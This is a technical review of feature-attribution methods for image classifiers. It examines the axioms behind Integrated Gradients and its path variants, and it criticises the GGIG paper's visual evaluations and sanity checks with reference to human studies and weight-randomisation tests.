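Blur IG, Spectral IG and Manifold IG choose their paths without using the classifier's gradients, so they are linear once the path is fixed. They do not preserve symmetry, because two pixels that are equal at both ends of the path can differ along it. FRInGe and SIGMA use the model to choose where the path ends, and Local Path Integration uses the model's logits to choose its references, so none of these three methods is linear. Local Path Integration's scores sum to the output minus the average output at its references.

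### What symmetry singles out

To justify IG's straight-line path, Sundararajan and colleagues stated a theorem that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The theorem is false as worded. Lerma and Lucas showed that, for a path along which no feature reverses direction, symmetry requires only that two features that are equal at both ends stay equal all the way.

Lerma and Lucas's counterexample is a rule that draws a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 2), given by (t², t² + t) for t from 0 to 1. For x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the curve gives attributions of about (1.17, 0.83) and IG gives (1, 1), although both rules preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without some justification. Kapishnikov and colleagues proved that Guided IG, a more practical case, also preserves symmetry, because interchangeable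 pixels with equal values have equal derivatives and so move together.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change and the model is adjusted to match. Among single paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies this axiom and preserves symmetry. Suppose every feature that changes is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These features now have equal endpoints, so symmetry makes them move together, and undoing the rescaling leaves a straight line. The curve violates the axiom. If x₂ is measured in units twice as large, the input (1, 2) becomes (1, 1), the rule gives a straight line, and the scores change to (1, 1).

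Invariance to units matters most for data that mix quantities such as income and age, and less for photographs, whose pixels already share a scale. GGIG lacks this invariance. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the derivative with respect to income by a thousand, so the choice of unit could change which feature GGIG ranks first.

The repaired theorem compares only single paths chosen independently of the model. It does not rule out Guided IG, which does not satisfy linearity, or methods that average over several paths. One such method, from game theory, averages over every order in which features can be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it satisfies the same axioms.

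Their claim that only path methods satisfy the other axioms also needed correction. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* traced the problem to differences between neural networks and the cost functions for which economists had proved the original result. The paper added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused features are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. These results depend heavily on linearity, so they give someone who does not need it little reason to prefer the straight line.

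### No-Cancellation Completeness

Salek and Enguehard propose a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

Ordinary completeness allows large positive and negative scores to cancel in the total, and this axiom rules this out. The motivation came from the paper's half-moons network, where IG gave some points a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other.

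Their theorem states that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic under Geodesic IG's metric, where a path's length is the sum of the output's rises and falls. It assumes that F has continuous derivatives and that any points on the path where the gradient is zero are isolated. They conclude that Geodesic IG is the only path method that satisfies the axiom. However, the theorem is false in both directions.

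Under this metric, all paths on which the output keeps rising are equally short, whatever their direction, so geodesics do not always run parallel to the gradient, contrary to the first claim in the proof. If they did, each feature's contribution over a short step would be its squared derivative times a factor common to all features, so all contributions would have the same sign. The proof also relies on the standard equation for geodesics, which needs a metric that gives every direction a non-zero length. This metric gives zero length to every direction in which the output is momentarily constant.

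The function F = x₁ + x₂ is a counterexample to the theorem. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, −1). Both derivatives are 1 everywhere, so every path gives the scores (2, −1). Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The output rises steadily along the straight line, so that line is a shortest path, yet it violates the axiom. A path parallel to the gradient would follow the diagonal and never reach (2, −1). Salek and Enguehard expect the theorem to hold approximately if the metric includes a little ordinary distance, but that cannot help here, since no path satisfies the axiom.

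For the other direction, the proof assumes that a feature with a positive total contribution never contributes negatively along the path, but a positive total can include negative contributions. For example, let F(x) = x and consider a path from 0 to 1 that overshoots to 1.5 before coming back. The attribution is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output, so the axiom holds. But the path has length 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, while the shortest path has length 1.

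The theorem rests on a confusion between an output that rises and later falls and features that push the output in opposite directions at the same time. A path on which the output never reverses is indeed a shortest path under this metric. A path that follows the gradient throughout also satisfies the axiom, but it rarely ends at the chosen input.

The error matters because Salek and Enguehard describe the theory, rather than their algorithms, as their core contribution. The method's tests on images do not use true geodesics, so the error does not affect their results.

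Even a correct theorem would not settle whether attributions should satisfy this axiom. In x₁ + x₂, the second feature lowers the output by 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret the sign of an attribution as showing whether the feature contributed to a rise or a fall in the output. Together with completeness, the new axiom would forbid negative scores whenever the output rises overall. For min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1) at (2, 2), where the two effects cancel, both scores would have to be 0.

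A model can also depend on opposing contributions to work. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal by subtracting the noise. x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning it has no statistical association with the target but still improves the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, IG and many other methods for giving such variables importance. GGIG also does this, with scores of (1, −1). The criticism is fair if the user wants to learn which variables carry information about the target, but a score of 0 for x₂ would be wrong if the user wants to know what the model does.

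Non-decreasing positivity is a more reasonable restriction. It forbids negative scores only when moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output, and IG already satisfies it.

### What users can infer from a score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many methods, using a positive score to infer that increasing the feature would increase the output may be no better than guessing, though people often make this inference.

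Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, for instance that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user has one success rate for models that fit the first description and another for models that fit the second. Guessing without looking at the attributions, such as by tossing a coin, gives two rates that add up to 100%. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no way of using the attributions guarantees a higher sum across all models of both kinds.

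An example with one feature x, baseline 0 and input 1 shows why. One model returns x. Another rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1. Yet a small increase in x from the input raises the first output and lowers the second. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input and bends the function further away until the total change matches. This requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a model class that can represent such bends, as ReLU networks easily can.

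Bilodeau and colleagues use a weaker condition than the usual linearity axiom. It requires only that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Guided IG fails the full axiom but meets this condition, because on such a sum every path between fixed endpoints gives each feature the change in its own function. The theorem therefore covers Guided IG, and also Geodesic IG if the path's endpoints are fixed. IG satisfies both requirements in the theorem, so the result differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

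The vanilla gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably show whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. Methods that are both complete and linear can fail even at this.

The theorem does not apply to GGIG for the same reason, but GGIG lacks the vanilla gradient's reliability. Suppose one model returns x, while another rises with slope 1 until x = 0.9 and then falls with slope −1. At x = 1, the vanilla gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly distinguishes the models. GGIG gives 1 for both because it keeps the positive slope from below x = 0.9. Important Direction Gradient Integration is complete but fails even the weaker form of linearity, so the theorem does not apply to it either. With a single feature, though, it attributes the whole output change to x, so it cannot distinguish the first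 pair of models.

The theorem is about worst-case models, which training might make rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope at the input had opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared attributions with the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. IG was close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests were demanding because they treated single pixels as features, so an attribution map could fail them and still identify the right region.

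These results concern small changes near the input. They show that IG's attributions are a poor guide to the effects of such changes, but not that IG incorrectly divides up the change in the model's output from the baseline.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for correlated features. No ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it leaves no pair undecided. The proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If two pixels are always equal in the training data, for example, one model can rely on the first and another on the second. A ranking faithful to each model changes when retraining switches the pixel the model relies on, and a stable ranking is wrong about one of the models unless it ties the pixels. The limit applies to both GGIG and IG.

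For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Their example tests whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. GGIG has no such guarantee, and each of its 10,200 gradients takes more computation than a run of the model.

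## Judging the maps by eye

Rahman and colleagues rely heavily on pictures to argue for GGIG. They explained the predictions of ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs and printed GGIG's maps beside those of the vanilla gradient, IG and an edge detector. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier, so its map shows how convincing a picture can look when it contains no information about the network.

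### GGIG's ImageNet maps

Some of the pictures show complete maps. Others keep only the pixels with the highest attributions, the top 5% for a gazelle and the top 10% for a set that includes a leopard. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 10% is about 5,000 pixels. Every method's map keeps the same number of pixels, so none can look tidier just by marking fewer. But the cutoff hides the rest of each map, including the strongest evidence against the class.

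Rahman and colleagues call GGIG's maps "more convincing from the human standpoint". They report that in the gazelle picture, GGIG makes the animal's details clearly noticeable and drops the "undesirable regions". In the set cut to 10%, they find GGIG the least noisy of the methods. They say the vanilla gradient and IG mark many redundant or unexpected parts of the image and are highly susceptible to edges, whereas GGIG mostly avoids sharp changes, as on the leopard. The edge detector marks edges all over the scene.

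The only people who gave this verdict were the method's inventors, who knew which method had produced each map. They had no independent way to tell which regions were undesirable, since the network may have used the background too. Nobody had to use the maps for a task, such as guessing the network's answer.

The choice of photographs is another weakness. Several captions describe the images as "selected", but the paper gives no rule for selecting them. If GGIG and IG each looked better on half of all photographs, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that six drawn at random would all favour GGIG, but someone choosing by hand could easily find six that did.

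### Rules for choosing examples

Martino and Tschiatschek described the rule they used to choose most of FRInGe's example pictures. For each of six networks, they ranked the images by how much FRInGe outscored seven other methods on average. The ranking combined four automatic scores, two of which counted ten times as much as the others. They then printed two images from the top of the ranking, two from near the middle and two from the bottom.

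A reader can therefore see FRInGe's failures as well as its successes, and the middle pair gives some idea of an ordinary result. FRInGe scored worst on the bottom pair, but its maps may look worse on other images. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that the six images are not a random sample. The main part of their paper still uses "selected" examples, although in one of them, on ResNet-18, FRInGe's smoothing blurs the object's boundaries.

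To compare FRInGe with FRInGe-B, a version that needs less compute, they chose images by a stricter procedure. They put the images in a fixed shuffled order and picked an ear, a bubble and a drake before computing any attributions. They required only that all six networks be more confident about the original photograph than about the altered versions used for scoring. The maps and their scores therefore couldn't influence the choice, but three photographs are too few to rank the methods.

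The way a map is drawn also affects how readers judge it. Martino and Tschiatschek add up the absolute attributions of the three colour channels, cap the largest 1% of values, and rescale each map separately to the range 0 to 1. Without the cap, a few very large values could turn the rest of a map almost black, which readers could easily mistake for a lack of noise. Rahman and colleagues reprint their maps in several colour schemes, so readers can check whether an impression depends on the palette, but not whether it depends on the scaling.

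### Resemblance to the input

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that visual inspection can be unreliable, because changes too small for people to see can completely change a network's prediction. For MNIST, they therefore measured how closely each map resembled the digit it explained. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and compared them in four ways.

Spearman correlation compares the pixels' ranking by brightness with their ranking by attribution. Weighted Jaccard similarity takes the smaller and larger of the two values at each pixel, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Mean squared error is reversed so that a higher score means a closer match. The table gives the medians, with an added row for a "map" that is just a copy of the digit.

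| Map | Spearman correlation | Weighted Jaccard | Structural similarity | Reversed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.525 | 0.210 | 0.167 | 0.413 |
| IG | 0.516 | 0.214 | 0.170 | 0.414 |
| GGIG | 0.533 | 0.332 | 0.244 | 0.540 |
| Copy of the input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GGIG comes first among the three methods on every measure, but the copy easily beats it without using the network. The copy would also get a perfect score for an untrained network, or for one that labels every digit a 7. Rahman and colleagues explicitly assume that a map is a better explanation the more it captures of the input's structure and distribution. This assumption fails whenever the network relies on something other than the visible strokes. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 partly by the black gaps on its left side. An accurate map might highlight those gaps, which would lower its score.

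Rahman and colleagues left out IG's factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ partly because maps dominated by the input "may deceive human understanding", but such maps score better on the MNIST measures.

GGIG's lead is also uneven. On Spearman correlation, it is only 0.008 ahead of the vanilla gradient, and the standard deviation of scores between images is about 0.05. Its large gains are on measures that depend on the values and not just their order. This may be because GGIG's maximum removes negative attributions.

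Suppose a map perfectly matches a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones. If the attribution of one background pixel changes from 0 to −1, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 moves the rest of the background from 0 to 0.5, which turns it grey. The weighted Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.23, while the Spearman correlation falls only to 0.996. If Rahman and colleagues rescaled signed attributions, this would have distorted the vanilla gradient and IG maps much more than the GGIG maps, which contain few negative values. They do not specify whether they took absolute values first.

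### Clean maps that reconstruct the image

A map can closely resemble the input and reveal almost nothing about the network's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two older methods known for their clean maps. Both methods change the backward pass by replacing any negative gradient that reaches a ReLU unit with 0.

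Nie and colleagues analysed a small network with random weights. It has one layer of filters applied to small patches of the image, a layer of ReLUs, and a layer that adds up the results into class scores. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

A ReLU unit is on only if its filter responds positively to a patch of the image, so the filter's weights partly match the patch. The average of all such filters therefore looks like the patch. The vanilla gradient multiplies each filter by the weight that connects it to the class score. In a random network, these connecting weights are positive as often as negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters whose connecting weights are negative. The rest don't cancel, so their average reproduces the patch,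 and together the patches rebuild the picture.

In an experiment on an untrained network with 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat from a photograph of a tabby cat. The vanilla gradient and DeconvNet produced noise, but DeconvNet also recovered the cat once the network had a max-pooling layer.

Training makes the reconstruction partial, because the learned filters don't respond to patches without edges or other familiar patterns. This removes some of the background and makes the map look more selective, but the filtering depends very little on the class. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images and computed maps for two randomly chosen classes per image on a trained VGG-16. The two maps differed far more for the vanilla gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly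 so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient's noisier map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

This proof does not apply to GGIG, which collects ordinary gradients and removes negative values only at the end. In the random network, brightening or dimming the whole image switches no unit on or off, so every scaled input except the black one gives the same noisy gradient. GGIG would therefore return noise there too, apart from any changes during the short ascent. GGIG's clean maps must have some other cause, but being clean does not show that they explain the prediction. A simple check would be to compare GGIG's maps of one photograph for two classes, such as leopard and jaguar. Rahman and colleagues tested whether randomising the network's weights changes the maps, but not whether changing the class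 does.

### The case that clear maps are also more reliable

Zaher and colleagues, who proposed Manifold IG, argue that clarity and reliability can have the same cause. They build on research into perceptually aligned gradients, which look like the objects in the image and tend to occur in classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. In their view, the noise in an ordinary map comes largely from directions in which real photographs do not vary, which attackers also exploit. Keeping the path close to real photographs should therefore make the map clearer and harder to manipulate.

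They tested this with an attack that changes an image imperceptibly, so that IG's map resembles an unrelated image's map while the predicted class stays the same. They measured the structural similarity between each method's maps before and after the attack. On pet photographs, the similarity was 0.36 to 0.48 for IG and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG, depending on the network. On flowers, it was 0.35 to 0.41 for IG and 0.71 to 0.86 for Manifold IG.

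Stability alone would be weak evidence, since an edge detector's map also stays nearly the same when the image changes imperceptibly. Zaher and colleagues therefore also measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict for a perturbed image and the actual change. It fell from 7.65 with IG to 1.86 with Manifold IG on pets, and from 15.26 to 3.46 on flowers. These results support their argument better than the pictures do, because a map that ignored the network would be unlikely to predict changes in its output.

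However, the attack targeted IG's straight-line path. Zaher and colleagues did not test Manifold IG against an attack designed for its own path, and they acknowledge that someone might develop one. Training the classifiers on autoencoder reconstructions probably also favoured Manifold IG.

GGIG cannot rely on this evidence, because nothing keeps the images in its ascent close to real photographs.

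### What people can do with a map

Studies with outside participants can avoid the problem of inventors judging their own maps, but what the results can show depends on the question participants are asked. *AIM* (2025), which introduces a method for training image classifiers to focus on relevant regions, asked 107 people to compare heatmaps from an ordinary classifier and one trained with the new method. Both heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that shows important regions coarsely. Each person judged 25 images, giving 2,675 judgements in total, and participants strongly preferred the new classifier's heatmaps. The paper concludes that these fit human intuition about focusing on objects. That is a fair reading, but a preference for maps that highlight the object cannot show that the classifier used only the object. The significance test also seems to treat the 2,675 judgements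 as independent, although each person contributed 25 of them.

Hiding the source of each map removes one kind of bias. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated vanilla gradient maps from three differently trained networks, shown in random order, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Rahman and colleagues could have collected such ratings for GGIG, but the ratings would still be subjective impressions.

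Two other studies from 2026 asked people questions that had correct answers. In *MorphoSHAP*, 43 participants saw a heatmap and a masked image and had to name the object. Each person saw five examples from each of four methods, in random order. This tests whether a map reveals enough of the object to identify it, so an exact copy of the photograph would again do very well.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used photographs with at least two kinds of object and asked 200 people which class the model was focusing on. A map that only reproduced the photograph would not help them answer, because it would show every object equally well. The same question would suit GGIG, since a photograph of a dog beside a cat should produce different maps for "dog" and "cat".

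Predicting the model's behaviour on new images is harder. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 participants tried to learn how a classifier behaved. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes the same design, participants studied five examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, some saw attribution maps, some uninformative maps, and some no maps. Nobody saw a map during the test, so to predict well, participants had to have learned something general about the classifier.

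People tried to predict a classifier's decisions in three tasks. In one, the classifier had learned from a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals predicted it badly. In another, it sorted images that untrained people find difficult, and the third task used ImageNet. The methods tested included the vanilla gradient, IG and SmoothGrad. The maps' usefulness varied widely between tasks, and on ImageNet they did not help. Uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier than having no maps. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design, with a control group that sees no explanations.

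People often look at a saliency map to check whether a prediction is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested how well this works in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

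| Photographs | Model's prediction | People who judged it correct | People who picked the correct class from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Right | 72.4% | 71.2% |
| Birds | Wrong | 67.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | Right | 70.8% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 55.2% | 30.0% |

People believed most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. When the model was wrong, they picked the correct class little more often than by guessing. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what led the model to it, so this is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM. A fairer test is whether people can tell which class the model chose. For wrong predictions, they could do so 53.6% of the time on birds and 35.6% on ImageNet.

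Telling people the true class of the ImageNet photographs slightly reduced how often they picked the correct explanation, from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that the label may lead people to favour maps that line up with the object. Readers of the GGIG paper are in a similar position, because they can see that the photograph shows a gazelle before they judge its map. Automatic measures of how well the heatmaps located the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions.

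*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This problem affects the confidence ratings more than the choice among four explanations, because that choice has a right answer.

Some evidence suggests that saliency maps help experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that explained its predictions through named concepts, which they could correct. They were right 75% of the time without saliency maps and 81.7% of the time with them. But the sample was small and the p-value was 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

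People's confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to locate and describe the visual features that six image models had learned. Of the 377 participants whose answers they analysed, those describing DINOv2's features were the most confident, at 3.68 out of 5. Yet people located DINOv2's features less accurately than those of any other model, and their descriptions agreed the least. The study concerned models' internal features, not attribution maps, but a GGIG map could likewise seem clear to a viewer who learns little from it.

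Colin and colleagues also showed why such studies need a control. They repeated an older test in which people choose between two images, but replaced the most informative examples with nearly useless ones. For ResNet-50, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, probably because they could rule out the wrong answer. Without that control, researchers would have mistaken the extra 10 points for understanding.

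None of these studies included GGIG. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Kim, Meister and colleagues paid about $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people.

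## Controlled tests of the maps

In a controlled test, researchers change one thing, such as the network's weights or the background of a photograph, and check whether the map responds as it should. They don't have to decide which map looks best, but they need to know what the right response is, and most disputes about these tests are over that question.

### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared its maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. In the main version, they randomised one layer at a time, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the image until no trained weights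 were left.

When the weights of Inception v3 and two smaller networks were randomized, the vanilla gradient changed a lot, but guided backpropagation hardly changed. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method roughly rebuilds the input image in a random network.

IG's result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In its maps of a junco, the bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

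The cause is IG's factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which sets every black pixel's score to 0 when the baseline is black. For a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones, the absolute maps of two networks with unrelated gradients have a rank correlation of about 0.99, because both maps rank all the white pixels above all the black ones. If the maps keep their signs, about half of the white pixels rank below the black ones in each map, but which pixels these are is unrelated between the two maps, so the expected correlation is 0.

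A second test trained networks the same way but on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Vanilla gradient maps again changed substantially. IG's attributions changed sign in many places, yet the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

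Rahman and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on Inception v3 and published the maps from each stage. They concluded that GGIG is as sensitive to the weights as the vanilla gradient and IG, which they ran without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They judged this by eye and gave no similarity scores. The visible changes show that GGIG's maps depend on the weights, but they aren't enough to show that the three methods are equally sensitive.

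### What the randomisation test can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images distorts the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. Their maps would then be similar because both are correct, and the similarity would not be evidence against the method that produced them.

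They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired small ImageNet photographs so that one, such as an espresso, determined the label and the other, such as a baboon, was irrelevant. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network, so it passed the test, as the vanilla gradient did.

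These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights and can separate two objects in a task built for that purpose. It can still be uninformative about the photographs people want explained. On a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues found that the method's maps barely changed with the class they were meant to explain.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the test rewards noise. Structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, contains the factor

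(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. The covariance of two unrelated maps is 0, which makes the whole factor almost 0. A map of random dots therefore gets a nearly perfect score without containing any information about the network. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them over smoother maps.

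Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising a network's layers from the top down leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the top layers are randomised.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive. Suppose a random unit receives two groups of signals of the same size, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the large signals add up to a positive total, the chance that the small ones exceed it is at most about 3%. The parts of the image that produced the large signals will therefore usually still dominate the output. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer near the output left the logits strongly correlated with their original values.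 A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so a method could score better only by being less faithful.

Binder and colleagues still agree that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes some of the advantage that noisy methods have. The similarity scores of the gradient methods rose sharply, which is a worse result on this test. However, the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only part of the differences.

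The second version does not compare the two maps at all. It sorts each map's attributions into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

(ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network)

This test is based on the idea that a random network should produce a less orderly map. It changed the rankings considerably, moving guided backpropagation above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the 2018 result. The test also has flaws. In some settings, a map of random numbers narrowly outranked SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Every real method's map changed somewhat after randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that all of these methods pass the yes-or-no test.

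More recent work confirms that the results of these tests depend heavily on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps that SplitLRP, an attribution method, produced before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, so SplitLRP seemed insensitive to the change, but their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves structural similarity out of its tests because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

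*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map built into an image classifier. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can be high merely because all the values in both maps are positive. IG's cosine similarity fell to 0.628, but this does not necessarily make IG the better explanation.

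Sarpong and Commey describe randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. GGIG's pass on Inception v3 rules out a serious defect, but it gives no reason to prefer GGIG to the vanilla gradient, which also passes and needs much less compute.

### Adding noise to the weights

Rahman and colleagues proposed a check of their own, called σ-perturbation, to complement randomisation. It keeps the trained weights w and adds random noise to all of them:

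w′ = w + N(0, εI), where 0 ≤ ε ≤ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the network's weights, and ε controls the amount of noise. Rahman and colleagues expect that as ε grows, the probability the network assigns to its prediction will fall to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and the similarity between the new map and the original will fall to 0.

The vanilla gradient, IG and GGIG all passed the check, so it cannot rank them. As the noise increased, the probability fell and the top 10% of pixels in each map looked less and less like the original selection. An edge detector would fail, because its output does not depend on the weights.

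Adding noise to the weights has an advantage over randomising from the top, because the noise reaches every layer at once. Small amounts of noise could be especially useful, because they should barely affect the network's predictions and so should barely affect a good map. A map of fresh random dots would change completely even with no noise in the weights. Comparing how quickly the maps and the predictions change could therefore identify noisy methods that score well under full randomisation. Rahman and colleagues require the similarity to fall gradually, but they show this in pictures and do not measure how fast it falls.

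It is unclear whether ε is the standard deviation of the noise or its variance. If it is the standard deviation, the new weights have a correlation of about 0.71 with the old ones even at the maximum, ε = σ, and much of what the network learned may survive. If it is the variance, as in the usual notation, the noise for weights with σ = 0.02 has a standard deviation of up to 0.14, seven times σ, and the correlation can fall to 0.14.

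The requirement that the probability fall to 1/C concerns the network rather than its maps, so no attribution method can pass or fail it. The probability also need not fall to 1/C, because a network's confidence depends on how far apart its logits are, and noise can push them further apart. With two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 0.99995, even if the difference comes from noise.

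Noise as large as the weights can have this effect. In a layer of random weights, such noise makes the typical output about 1.4 times as large. Over 16 such layers, the outputs would grow 256-fold unless the network rescales its signals. Trained weights are not random, so the real figure would differ, but a heavily perturbed network could easily assign nearly all its probability to an arbitrary class.

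The original class's average probability can pass this check even when every perturbed network is fully confident. Suppose the noise makes each network assign a probability of 1 to a single class, chosen at random from 1,000. The original class then gets a probability of 1 in one network out of 1,000 and 0 in the others, so its average is 1/1,000, as the check requires. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels are a related case. They had learned nothing useful about new images, but their training had rewarded confident predictions and did not penalize confidence on unfamiliar digits.

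Hedström and colleagues did find that networks became less certain after full randomisation. But they replaced the weights instead of adding noise to them, and the usual methods for drawing new weights are designed to stop signals from growing as they pass through the layers.

The requirement about the maps is also flawed, because Rahman and colleagues allow any measure of similarity. GGIG's maps contain few negative values, so some measures can never get close to 0. If each pixel's score is the largest of 50 independent random values with mean 0, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Weighted Jaccard similarity, which Rahman and colleagues used on MNIST, is about 0.5 for unrelated maps whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rank correlation would be a better choice because its expected value for unrelated maps is 0.

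The definition also does not specify which class the second map should explain. If noise changes the network's prediction from "leopard" to "jaguar", the map may change because it now explains a different class.

### A checkerboard behind the object

Adebayo and colleagues also studied why some maps look like the output of an edge detector. They analysed a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In an evenly coloured area, the same units are on around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient changes at an edge because different units are on there. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

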